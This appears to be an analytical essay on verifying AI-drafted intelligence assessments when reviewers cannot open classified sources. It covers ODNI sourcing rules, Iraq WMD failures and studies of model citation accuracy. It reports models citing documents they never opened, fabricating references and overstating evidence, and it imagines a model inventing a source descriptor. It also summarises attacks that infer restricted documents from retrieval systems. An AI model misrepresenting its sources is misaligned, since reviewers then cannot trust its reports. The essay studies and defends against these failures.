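Removing a name doesn't always hide the person's identity. *SD-RAG* gives the example of a user who knows that a database contains only one John Doe and asks what offense he committed. The system replies that "a man" didn't pay for his parking spot, which tells the user what John Doe did.

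A patient user can also work out whether a particular document is in the collection by asking questions that the system could answer only if it had that document. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, count 64 papers on attacks, 16 of them mainly about inferring or extracting protected content. Several users working together do better than one. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) tested a system with built-in privacy protection and measured how well an attacker could tell whether a target document was present, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One account scored 0.598, and twenty accounts together scored 0.814.

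Some newer designs build the access rules into the list of numbers that represents each passage. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) found that these designs were good at preventing forbidden retrieval, but the numbers could still reveal which documents fell under the same access policy. In an intelligence agency, that could expose which documents belong to the same compartment.

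This makes silent omission harder to fix. The best reports of missing evidence in Tallam's tests identify the restricted area, the missing document and the conclusions it affects. A company may tell an employee that a liability annex exists, but an intelligence agency often can't reveal that a document exists, for the same reason that it sometimes refuses to confirm or deny having a record. The agency could attach a notice to every answer saying that the search covered only documents the user may read. Because the notice would appear whether or not the system had removed anything, it wouldn't reveal a removal, but it also wouldn't help the reviewer decide which claims to doubt. Logging each removal where only someone with wider access can see it would be more useful, because that person could judge whether the missing document changes the answer.

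## What source citations and descriptions reveal without the source

A reviewer who cannot open a cited report can usually still read the endnote that cites it. American agencies have detailed rules for these notes. McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) traces the rules to a 2004 law that Congress passed after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. ODNI later put them into two directives. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how analysts cite and describe their sources, and Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the quality of the analysis.

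### What the notes must contain

Directive 206 covers only the types of report that agencies have placed on a central list, and only once an agency has reviewed a report and sent it to readers outside the agency. It doesn't cover an answer in a chat window or a summary that an analyst gives to a supervisor within the agency.

In a report on the list, the analyst must add a source reference citation, a numbered endnote, whenever the text names a source or makes a specific judgment that depends on one. The endnote gives the source's originator, number, title and date. It also gives two classifications, one for the whole source and one for the information the analyst took from it. A reviewer reading a Secret paragraph whose endnote lists a Top Secret source at least knows why they can't open the source.

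Analysts must cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. If they follow this rule, three agencies' reports of one intercept won't look like three sources.

A source descriptor briefly describes the quality of one source. It can cover how the source got the information, the source's motives, possible deception, and the information's age. For a classified report, the analyst must take the descriptor from the report itself and flag and explain any substantial change. ODNI also calls for a descriptor when the information is much older than the document that contains it. If the Minab target record had included such a descriptor, reviewers would have had a warning that the imagery was old.

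ODNI "strongly" encourages, but does not require, a source summary statement, which assesses all the sources together. It should identify which sources matter most and which ones conflict. A reviewer worried about completeness would learn more from this statement than from any endnote. Analysts may add appended reference citations for background material that did not affect the analysis, but not merely to show how widely they searched. This keeps the notes short, but it also means the reviewer can't tell from them what the drafter looked for and failed to find.

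Directive 203 also requires analysts to distinguish in their writing between what their sources reported and what they themselves assume or conclude, and to acknowledge significant contrary information. They must use words for probability consistently, so that "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Confidence describes the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, so an analyst can have low confidence in a judgment that something is very likely. To avoid confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

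### What readers lose under the exceptions

Section D.4 of Directive 206 makes the endnotes subject to secrecy rules. If a full endnote would be more highly classified than the main text, the analyst may omit parts of it, as long as someone with the right access could still find the source. The analyst may have to omit the title, which is the reader's best clue to the subject. An agency that prepares a less classified copy should keep the sourcing, but may change or remove it if necessary. Sometimes only a standard identifier remains. The reader can give it to a colleague with access, but has no date, originator or descriptor to assess.

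Some readers get no endnotes. If a report includes a tearline version, which is written for a wider audience, the endnotes go before it, so people who receive only that version don't see them. Agencies also remove all sourcing before they release a report to the public. Readers with the least access to the sources therefore tend to get the poorest descriptions of them. The agency must keep the fully sourced version on file, but this helps only readers who can reach someone allowed to open it.

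Section D.7 lets an agency ask ODNI to exempt a whole type of report from particular requirements when it expects urgent mission needs to consistently prevent compliance. Every report of that type could then omit anything from one endnote detail to all the sourcing. A reader who doesn't know about the exemption can't tell whether the drafter was allowed to leave the information out or forgot to include it.

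A separate provision, D.8, lets an agency send out a report without full sourcing in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation. The agency must reissue the report with the sourcing within 30 days. A commander could therefore have to decide whether to board a moving ship before receiving the endnotes.

The directive also requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year, which may help investigators. ODNI's examples include "a chat session transcript". ODNI wrote this in 2015 and presumably had conversations between people in mind, but the wording also fits an exchange with a chatbot.

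### A worked example

Suppose a model helps to draft this assessment for a reviewer with a Secret clearance:

> Unit X likely moved missiles out of its main base on 3 May.¹ We have moderate confidence in this judgment because a source with direct access reported the move, and imagery from the next day shows fresh vehicle tracks at the gate.²
>
> Note 1: Agency A, report A-1147, 4 May, title withheld. Information used: Secret. Full report: Top Secret. The source has direct access to the base and a mostly accurate record.
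>
> Note 2: Agency B, imagery report B-302, 5 May, title withheld. Information used: Secret. Full report: Top Secret. The satellite took the image on 4 May, when cloud covered part of the base.

The reviewer may not open either report but can still test several things.

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can test | What the reviewer cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Report number A-1147 | Whether an index lists it, or Agency A confirms that it exists | Whether the report mentions missiles |
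| Report date of 4 May | Whether the report could describe an event on 3 May | Whether the source gave 3 May as the date of the move |
| "Direct access" and a "mostly accurate record" | Whether this fits "moderate confidence" | Whether Agency A described the source this way |
| Image taken on 4 May, partly cloudy | Whether tracks alone could show that missiles moved | Whether the image shows fresh tracks |
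| "Likely" and "moderate confidence" | Whether the wording follows Directive 203 | Whether contrary reporting exists |

These tests can catch mistakes. A report dated 1 May could not describe a move on 3 May, and "high confidence" would be hard to defend with one human source and a cloudy photograph. The reviewer can also tell that vehicle tracks don't identify missiles, so the missile claim rests almost entirely on A-1147, which is the source to check if there is time for only one.

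Suppose A-1147 mentions only the covered trucks from the earlier example. The assessment still passes every test in the middle column. The report exists, its date fits, and the descriptor may be a word-for-word copy. The error is the word "missiles", and readers can't detect it from the endnote because the required details don't show what the source reported, beyond anything the title reveals.

A failed lookup doesn't show that the model invented A-1147, since the index may hide reports that the reviewer isn't allowed to see.

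### An author who may not have read the source

Endnotes work fairly well between human analysts because an analyst who cites a report has usually opened it. The endnote is therefore indirect evidence that someone with access at least roughly compared the claim with the source. Directive 206 doesn't explicitly require authors to read the source, presumably because nobody thought that was necessary. It requires an endnote when a judgment "depends on a source", which assumes the author knows what the judgment depends on. Analysts sometimes cite reports they have only skimmed, or copy an endnote from an older product, but a supervisor can ask them about it.

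A model can cite a real report such as A-1147 for a claim without having checked the claim against it. It can also write that a source has "direct access" and "a mostly accurate record" just because descriptors often contain such phrases. An invented descriptor may do more harm than a wrong citation, because the reviewer relies on the descriptor to judge the source's credibility and it has no endnote of its own.

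Software could reduce this second risk by copying descriptors directly from the source reports instead of having the model write them. ODNI's *Source Citations* provides some of the groundwork by defining a machine-readable format for endnotes, partly to make judgments easier to trace back to collected information. Copying would not help with the first risk, because an accurately copied endnote can still be attached to the wrong sentence.

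Models that search the web often cite documents they have not opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that models wrote in answer to 65 research questions. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 cited 496 documents and opened 95 of them, or 19%. For the rest, it relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 cited 1,458 documents and opened 34, or 2%. Each model wrote about two-thirds of its reports without opening any of the documents it cited.

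The access-filtered systems described earlier usually retrieve passages, and a passage can easily leave out the sentence in which the originator expresses doubt. A classified system could give the model whole reports instead.

### How often model citations support their claims

The most basic failure is a citation to something that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses that models cited were fabricated. A reviewer with a complete index could catch the classified equivalent, an invented report number. The paper also cites results from FACT, a 2025 method for testing whether a cited page supports the claim, on which OpenAI's Deep Research scored 78% and Claude with web search scored 94%.

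A later and apparently harsher test produced much lower scores. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts.

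These figures show that a reviewer gains little from confirming that a source is real and relevant. With GPT-5.4, every link worked, 93.7% of the pages were relevant and 47.7% of the citations passed the fact check. If every supported claim had a relevant source, 51% of the relevant citations supported their claims (47.7 ÷ 93.7), so confirming relevance raises the chance of support only from 48% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5, which did best, the same calculation gives a rise from 77% to 80%.

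More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, including searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who checked only for that would have missed the decline.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the scoring. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation as a failure when support was uncertain. When a passage ended with a citation, they applied that citation to all the uncited sentences before it, which may be more than it was meant to cover. Another model scored the citations, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. These choices may explain part of the gap between their results and FACT's.

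Newer models still overstate their evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate claims from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). On one set of questions, the share of claims rated 3 or worse was 27% for OpenAI's Sol 5.6, 29% for Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. The models often combined individually supported findings into a conclusion that no source had reached, as in the industrial valves example. A human checker agreed with only 62% of the scorer's ratings of 3 or worse, so the true rates may well be lower.

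Giving the models the full documents and telling them to match their claims to the evidence cut Luna's share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12%, and Sonnet 5's from 61% to 25%. Either step alone helped much less. An agency can do both, though this makes the inputs longer.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another before a lead agent writes the report. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the sentences tested. In one system, an agent that summarized several search results at once made mistakes in 62%. So a drafter would be wise to have a model summarize each intelligence report separately before combining the summaries.

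Many of the mistakes that Hirsch and colleagues found were lost or incomplete citations for claims that matched the agent's notes. In the AI-Q system, the lead agent caused 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the lead agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. So if a reviewer asks a colleague to check report A-1147, the colleague may correctly say that it doesn't support the claim, even though another report does.

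Sometimes a citation is missing because the model used a source without listing it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of chatbot claims were based on search results that the answer didn't cite. Other claims matched nothing the chatbot had retrieved and may have come from its training. In an intelligence report, a reviewer couldn't use the citations to trace either kind of claim to the right source.

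Human writers overstate their sources too, though probably less often. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which about 4,900 model summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to overgeneralize.

All of these tests used public material, so their percentages may not apply to classified reports. Classified reports may be easier to cite correctly because they have standard numbers and formats, but harder to summarize because their meaning often depends heavily on small qualifications.

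### What the rules require when AI wrote the text

In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, which, according to Federal News Network, replaced an unpublished 2017 standard and tells analysts how to cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. Pangea Research, which publishes guidance for open-source analysts, explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source. The analyst must give readers enough detail to judge what the tool contributed. For a text generator, this includes the model version, the prompt and any standing instructions, because changing any of these can change the answer. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said analysts could now cite AI answers and scores along with "how they were determined".

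ICS 206-01 covers publicly and commercially available information in any intelligence product, but it wasn't written for a model that summarizes intercepts or agents' reports. Even where it applies, a citation to the model doesn't replace a citation to the underlying source. If a data company resells somebody else's material, the analyst must identify where the material came from, and Directive 206 already requires citing the most original usable source. If an endnote identifies a model and a prompt, the reviewer knows to be careful and someone with access can run the request again, but the endnote doesn't show that A-1147 mentions missiles.

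Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies more broadly and states that intelligence staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis that draws on AI. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless operational or security concerns prevent it. AI systems must let analysts follow Directives 203 and 206 and keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public chatbots that an agency has not modified, so an analyst may be able to use one lawfully on unclassified material without triggering the disclosure rule.

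### Whether Directive 203 needs to change

McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst who wrote the report during a fellowship at Harvard, wants ODNI to amend Directive 203 for AI. The proposed text would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their "own, independent judgment" and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. McMahon points to studies in which office workers let AI tools replace their own judgment, and warns that the same habit could be catastrophic in intelligence work.

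McMahon's example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who runs stop lights and drives the wrong way down a one-way street. A model might summarize this as driving "evasively". That is a conclusion, because the suspect may just be a bad driver. McMahon wants the tool to list the observed actions, keep any interpretation separate and cite a basis for it. A reviewer with that list could question the interpretation without opening the surveillance report, but would still have to trust that the list is accurate.

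McMahon concedes that the existing text of Directive 203 may already cover some of this. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their "methodologies", which could include AI tools, and to watch for bias. But analysts may not know when AI shaped the material they are using, particularly if it sorted or processed the data before they searched it.

The case for leaving Directive 203 unchanged has become stronger since McMahon proposed amending it in June 2024. Seven months later, Directive 505 made staff accountable for AI-assisted analysis and tied AI systems to the existing sourcing rules. Directive 203 already requires analysts to support their judgments with evidence, and an unsupported sentence fails that requirement whether a model or a person wrote it. A separate AI clause could also go out of date quickly. The amendment would mainly add a reminder to the document that analysts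 must study every year.

ODNI does not appear to have made the change. Its announced amendments to Directive 203 concern annual training and the official who handles complaints about biased analysis. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list current in July 2026, still dates Directive 206 to January 2015 and ICS 206-01 to December 2024. That list omits known amendments to Directive 203, so it may also be missing a recent revision. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes Directive 203, Directive 206 and ICS 206-01.

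Neither McMahon's wording nor the existing rules would necessarily catch the error about Unit X. McMahon deliberately limited the amendment to analysts' judgments and excluded data that AI may have processed beforehand, but the model introduced the false word at that earlier stage, when it summarized a report. Directive 505 requires traceability, which shows a reviewer where to look but not whether anyone has checked the claim there. A narrower rule that made each endnote record who compared the claim with the cited report, and when, would help the reviewer more because it would restore information that an endnote used to imply.

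Software can enforce some of the current rules. Defense One reported that the CIA plans AI "coworkers" that are meant to compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards. Such a tool can find a missing endnote, or a sentence that combines "likely" with "high confidence". It can confirm that A-1147 has a descriptor, but not that the descriptor is true unless it can also read A-1147. Even then, the originator may have misjudged the source. The tool could also make the reviewer's job slightly harder, because a missing date or a clumsy descriptor is sometimes the only visible sign of careless work, and drafters will fix those before the reviewer sees them.

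## Iraq, 2002 to 2004: experts who could not see the reporting

The US sourcing rules grew out of mistakes about Iraq. Before the invasion of March 2003, American and British intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* reported in 2005 that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stocks of biological agent and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. Official inquiries later worked out who had read the most important reports and who had relied on other people's accounts of them.

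### The report that British experts could not read

The British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. John Scarlett, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), oversaw the drafting, and the committee approved the text. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), part of the Ministry of Defence, commented on the drafts. Brian Jones ran the DIS branch for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

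The draft stated as fact that Iraq had continued to produce chemical agents. Jones's staff thought this was probable but had seen nothing that showed it. They raised the problem at a drafting meeting on 17 September, at which nobody took minutes. An officer from the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6) replied that very sensitive new intelligence supported the wording, but that hardly anyone would be allowed to see it.

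This intelligence was a compartmented report that SIS had issued on 11 September, based on information from a new source. Jones later called it "Report X" in the New Statesman (2006). The Iraq Inquiry (2016), a broader investigation of Britain's part in the war, asked Jones's superiors whether they had read the report.

| DIS official | Read the report? | What the official relied on |
|---|---|---|
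| Joe French, head of the DIS | Yes | An expectation that the experts would at least get the background |
| Tony Cragg, French's deputy | No | SIS's view that the intelligence was good |
| Paul Roper, director of science and technology | No | A short telephone call from an SIS officer |
| Brian Jones and his staff | No | The SIS officer's statement at the meeting |

Roper also remembered being assured that both French and Cragg had seen the report, but Cragg had not. Scarlett believed that SIS had shown the report to the DIS.

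Jones put his reservations in writing on 19 September. He objected to the word "shows" where he thought the intelligence only indicated something. The next day his chemical weapons expert wrote that the intelligence he had seen had "NOT established beyond doubt" that production had continued, and suggested adding "probably". None of their superiors took these objections to Scarlett. Cragg thought the drafters already knew that the DIS scientists hadn't seen the report. Roper told the expert that whoever made the final judgment no doubt had access to it. According to Jones's New Statesman article, his bosses barred his staff from objecting further.

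The experts also disputed the dossier's best-known claim, that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. They had read the report behind that claim, so they could object specifically that the information was second-hand, that it didn't distinguish chemical from biological weapons, and that they had no other intelligence to support it. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) later called the report vague and ambiguous. The experts' managers overruled them here too, but both sides were arguing about the same evidence. On chemical production, the experts could object only that they hadn't seen the evidence, and they had no further argument once SIS had assured everyone that it existed.

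The Butler Review accepted that SIS had good reason to protect the new source behind the withheld report, but found no insurmountable obstacle to letting the experts read what the source had said. Keeping the report from them made the dossier's assessment of chemical production stronger than the intelligence justified. It also deprived SIS of the people best placed to judge whether the source was reliable. The JIC had no reason to know that the experts hadn't assessed the report. The Iraq Inquiry agreed with these findings, though not entirely independently, because its chairman, John Chilcot, had also sat on Butler's committee.

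Showing Jones the report would likely have put the word "probably" back into the dossier but left the claim in place. Roper recalled him saying that, on balance, he did believe Iraq had such weapons, but with less conviction than the draft implied. Jones might also have warned against relying so heavily on a source still on trial.

SIS issued a second report from the same source on 23 September, which mentioned chemical agents in glass containers. The Iraq Inquiry found that in early October somebody pointed out to SIS that chemical munitions did not typically use glass, and that the film *The Rock* had wrongly shown nerve agents in glass beads. A reader who knew the subject could raise this doubt without knowing who the source was. SIS withdrew both reports in July 2003. According to the inquiry, it had by then interviewed the person said to have supplied the information, who denied doing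 so.

### Curveball's route to Washington

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The commission did not name the foreign service that handled him, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies it as Germany's. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's branch for human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, it sent almost 100 of his reports to other US intelligence agencies, so CIA analysts were reading an American version of a German account of what Curveball had said.

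The Germans would not let the CIA interview Curveball. They said that he refused to speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he spoke no English. One American, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, did meet him in May 2000 to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, as his story implied. The result was inconclusive, but the employee noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover.

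Nobody took charge of establishing whether he was telling the truth. The Defense HUMINT Service regarded itself as a "conduit" and left the question to analysts. The analysts could check that his story was consistent and technically possible, and it was, but they could not test whether he had worked where he claimed. The Silberman-Robb Commission called it a major failure of tradecraft that the service did not even try to establish whether he was truthful.

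There were warnings about Curveball. In early 2001 the Germans described him as "out of control" and could not find him. The CIA passed this to its own biological weapons analysts but not to analysts at other agencies. That year two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path his mobile factories supposedly used. Analysts dismissed the images, speculating that the wall might be temporary and built to deceive them. In April 2002 another service, which also received Curveball's reporting, told the CIA that much of it was probably true but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

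The wall is the most instructive of these warnings because anyone with the imagery could compare it with Curveball's description without meeting him. This comparison revealed a discrepancy, but the analysts explained it away.

In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint assessment, a National Intelligence Estimate, that called the defector Curveball "credible". The agencies apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a reader who had only this description of him would naturally have taken it as a judgment of his general reliability. The estimate also left out that US agencies had never gained direct access to him and that he was known to be difficult to handle.

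At about the same time, a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. At a meeting in December, the division's officers argued that the agency should not rely on him, and a CIA weapons analyst argued just as strongly that it should. The memo written afterward began with the agencies' judgment, after "an exhaustive review", that he was credible, and mentioned unresolved questions further down. The commission found that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the chain of command.

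On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about the mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council. Both major US investigations traced the claim mainly to Curveball, according to the National Security Archive. The division chief said he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and had told its director, George Tenet, that the reporting had problems. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denied discussing Curveball with the division chief. The commission found no evidence that anyone warned Powell.

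After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program had begun there. Travel records showed he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident during a production run. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall.

Five senior German intelligence officials dispute part of this history. They told Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. This is hard to reconcile with the commission's account of the accident, and the officials had their own reputations to protect. If they are right, part of the American error was a lack of support, because US agencies attributed more to Curveball than he had said. The transcripts of his interviews would help settle the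 dispute. The CIA asked for them on 24 January 2003, twelve days before Powell spoke, and still didn't have them three days later.

British experts had less reason to doubt Curveball than the CIA did. SIS received reports on mobile factories through a liaison service, almost certainly from him, and Jones's branch could read intelligence on the subject. In his note questioning the chemical claims, Jones also wrote that the mobile production intelligence had made his staff "even more convinced" that Iraq was producing biological agents. Good analysts with access to a report could test its contents, but they did not learn from it that its source was lying.

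### One source counted several times

Agreement between reports is one of the few signs of credibility a reader can see without opening the sources. But it can be badly misleading, because two reports may come from the same person.

Suppose an analyst gives a claim odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. A report then arrives that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. When two reports are independent, the analyst multiplies by both ratios:

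final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio

After one report, the odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%. A second, independent report of the same strength raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second report only repeats the first source, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 50%.

A reader who cannot identify the sources cannot tell which figure applies. Averaging the two gives 65%, which is too high. Suppose a source makes such a report 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and a copy always agrees with its original. If the reader initially thinks that a shared source and two independent sources are equally likely, the probability that the claim is true is 60%. Agreement between the reports is itself a reason to suspect a shared source, because independent sources often disagree.

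Something similar happened with a supposed Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA had three reports from a foreign government's service, all based on one set of forged documents. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately found misspelled words, forged signatures and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A typed report of what the documents said could not have shown the flaws in the signatures or letterhead. The Butler Review concluded that the forgery did not undermine Britain's own claim that Iraq had sought uranium, because Britain had intelligence from several other sources and hadn't had the documents. An outsider cannot check this, but it is right to ask which reports would lose their support if a document were false.

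The estimate's case for mobile factories had a different weakness, because almost all the reports came from one person. The agencies attributed the case to multiple sources, but of the four, Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of those others a fabricator. If each of the four is given a ratio of 4, the same starting odds rise to 64 to 1, or 98%. Removing the known fabricator and giving the two remaining single reports a ratio of 1.5 each, since they were much thinner, lowers the odds to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If Curveball's reports also count for nothing, the probability is 36%. These ratios are invented, but they show that a reader told only that there were "multiple sources" could greatly overestimate the probability.

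Repetition and endorsement made the evidence look even broader. The commission criticized the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles for the president, because frequent items on one subject seemed to confirm each other even when they all relied on a single source. Several allied services met in 2001 and judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable, but they were assessing the same man's statements, so their agreement added no evidence. A reader who saw London and Washington reach the same conclusion about mobile factories could also have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

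Even a truly independent second source doesn't help much if it has little to report. In September 2002 SIS heard from a new informant about mobile fermentation systems, supposedly for making a protein supplement. The informant was suspicious of their purpose but did not connect them with biological warfare. The government nevertheless wrote in the dossier that recent intelligence "confirms" that Iraq's military had developed mobile facilities. Evidence of that kind might have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would move a probability of 50% to about 55%.

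An agency could reduce the counting problem without naming anyone by giving each source a stable code in its reports, or by stating at the end of an assessment how many independent sources support each main judgment. A code can help an enemy link reports and identify the source, so an agency might prefer the count. Someone with access to the source files would still have to do the counting and check whether two apparently separate informants heard the story from the same colleague. The Iraq Inquiry quotes Butler's finding that two sources produced about two-thirds of the intelligence reports circulated in 2002. One of them could report on weapons production and stocks only by repeating what others in his circle told him.

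### Withdrawn reports that stayed in use

An agency can recall a report after discovering that it is wrong. In these cases, the discovery, the recall and the news of the recall often came many months apart.

| Reporting | Early warning | Recall or withdrawal | Use after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | Fabrication notice, May 2002 | None before the war | National estimate, October 2002; Powell's speech, February 2003 |
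| Uranium from Niger | State Department doubts, October 2002 | April 2003 | CIA paper, January 2003 |
| SIS reports of September 2002 | Questions about glass containers, October 2002 | July 2003 | Reissued in combined form, April 2003 |
| Curveball | German doubts, autumn 2002 | May 2004 | Powell's speech, February 2003 |

In the exile group's case, the Defense HUMINT Service sent out a notice that the source was a fabricator but did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts who found the report later had to remember the notice and realize that it applied, which was difficult because it was not always clear from a report who its source was. One of the service's division chiefs, who knew about the notice, attended two meetings to check Powell's speech but raised no objection because he didn't know that the passage on mobile factories drew on this source.

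In April 2003, SIS reissued intelligence from one source in a combined report, which it labelled as a lightly edited composite of two earlier reports, according to the Iraq Inquiry. A careful reader of the combined report could therefore avoid counting it as new evidence, but someone who saw only a summary citing all three reports could not.

Withdrawing a report also doesn't ensure that the people who relied on it find out. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee published its own inquiry in September 2003 without mentioning that SIS had withdrawn the two September reports. Prime Minister Tony Blair and Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon learned of the withdrawal only through the Butler Review, a year after it happened, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. The Iraq Inquiry also found that SIS did not withdraw other reporting, on Iraq's intentions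 for using its weapons and on the mobile factories, until September 2004, two years after the dossier was published.

After the war, the Defense HUMINT Service began reissuing reports from sources it found had fabricated information, with the warning or recall notice attached electronically. By 2005 the CIA's director was working on a similar system to link reports, warnings and corrections across all the agencies. But the commission found that the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished papers and briefings had used a given report. The endnotes that ODNI later required should make this tracing easier, at least for papers that have them.

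In Britain, a Foreign Office minister, Symons (2004), told Parliament about the doubts over the 45-minute intelligence and the flaws in the reporting on biological agents. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) then set out how the government was carrying out Butler's conclusions. Evidence that any of these reforms worked is much harder to find than descriptions of them. A useful test would measure how long a recall takes to reach everyone who read a paper based on the withdrawn report. Without such figures, it is reasonable to believe that the American change fixed the fault with detached notices, but not to assume that recalls now reach ministers quickly.

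### Model summaries of a bad source

Jones's problem in 2002 can easily recur when a model filters documents by the drafter's permissions. A reviewer objects that the reports they can see don't justify a sentence, and the drafter answers that the system used others the reviewer isn't allowed to open. Even if this is true, it doesn't resolve the objection, because it doesn't show that anyone who understands the subject has read those reports. Butler's remedy was to let a suitable expert see such reports, which today would mean a second reader with the necessary clearance.

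Models can also repeat the counting error, and do it faster. A search for mobile factories in the files of 2002 would have returned dozens of passages from Curveball, each with its own report number. A model could truthfully write that many reports describe the factories, and every citation would pass a support check. To detect the common source, each report would need a code identifying its source, and the model or the reviewer would have to use it.

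Errors in the Iraq reporting differ from a language model's errors mainly in where they arise. Most of the Iraq reporting that turned out to be false seems to have passed fairly accurately from one office to the next, and the errors came from the source. There were exceptions, and the Butler Review found that the reports SIS received on mobile factories got an important technical detail wrong. Correct reports would have described the product as a slurry, which keeps less well than dried agent and would not have been suitable for stockpiling. SIS had no direct access to the source until well after the war, so it could not check the detail with him. A language model adds another stage at which details can change, even when the original source is excellent.

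The two risks combine. Suppose a correct summary of a report would justify a probability of 50%, and there is a 90% chance that the model's summary is correct. If the summary is wrong, assume that the reviewer returns to the starting figure of 20%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%. A second model rereading the same report might raise the chance of a correct summary to 99%, but the overall probability would still be just under 50%. Further rereading cannot raise it above 50%, because every model is reading the same source.

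A well-built system could handle recalled reports better than agencies did in 2002. If it logs every report the model read for each answer, an agency that recalls a report can find the affected summaries in seconds and warn their readers. The log has to include reports the model used without citing. It also has to stay attached to a summary when somebody pastes it into another document, or a later model will retrieve that document and cite it as a new source.

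## Checking by a second person who has access

In a delegated check, a person with access compares the draft with its sources and tells the result to a reviewer who is not allowed to read them. The Butler Review argued for something similar for the Iraq report that British experts could not read. A careful checker can settle whether the sources support the claims, and one who knows a source's history can also comment on its credibility. But the reviewer still sees none of the evidence, so they can rely on the check only as far as they can find out how the checker did it.

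### From a paragraph to a list of claims

The checker first splits the AI-generated text into separate claims. The sentence "Unit X moved missiles out of its main base on 3 May to avoid inspectors" contains at least four: what moved, where from, when and why. The checker matches each claim to a passage in a source, because a report can confirm the date and contain nothing about inspectors, then reads the passage and records whether it supports the claim.

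The first step, listing the claims, can easily miss some. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used software to split AI-written search summaries into claims, and two people then examined 100 of the summaries. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the software had missed 273 facts, about 17% of the total. People may do no better. In *FactReview* (2026), participants who listed the checkable claims in scientific papers found, on average, 68% of the claims in a combined list made by people and software. Nobody checks a claim that is missing from the list, or records it as unchecked. Numbering the claims in the draft itself is safer, because a sentence without a number stands out.

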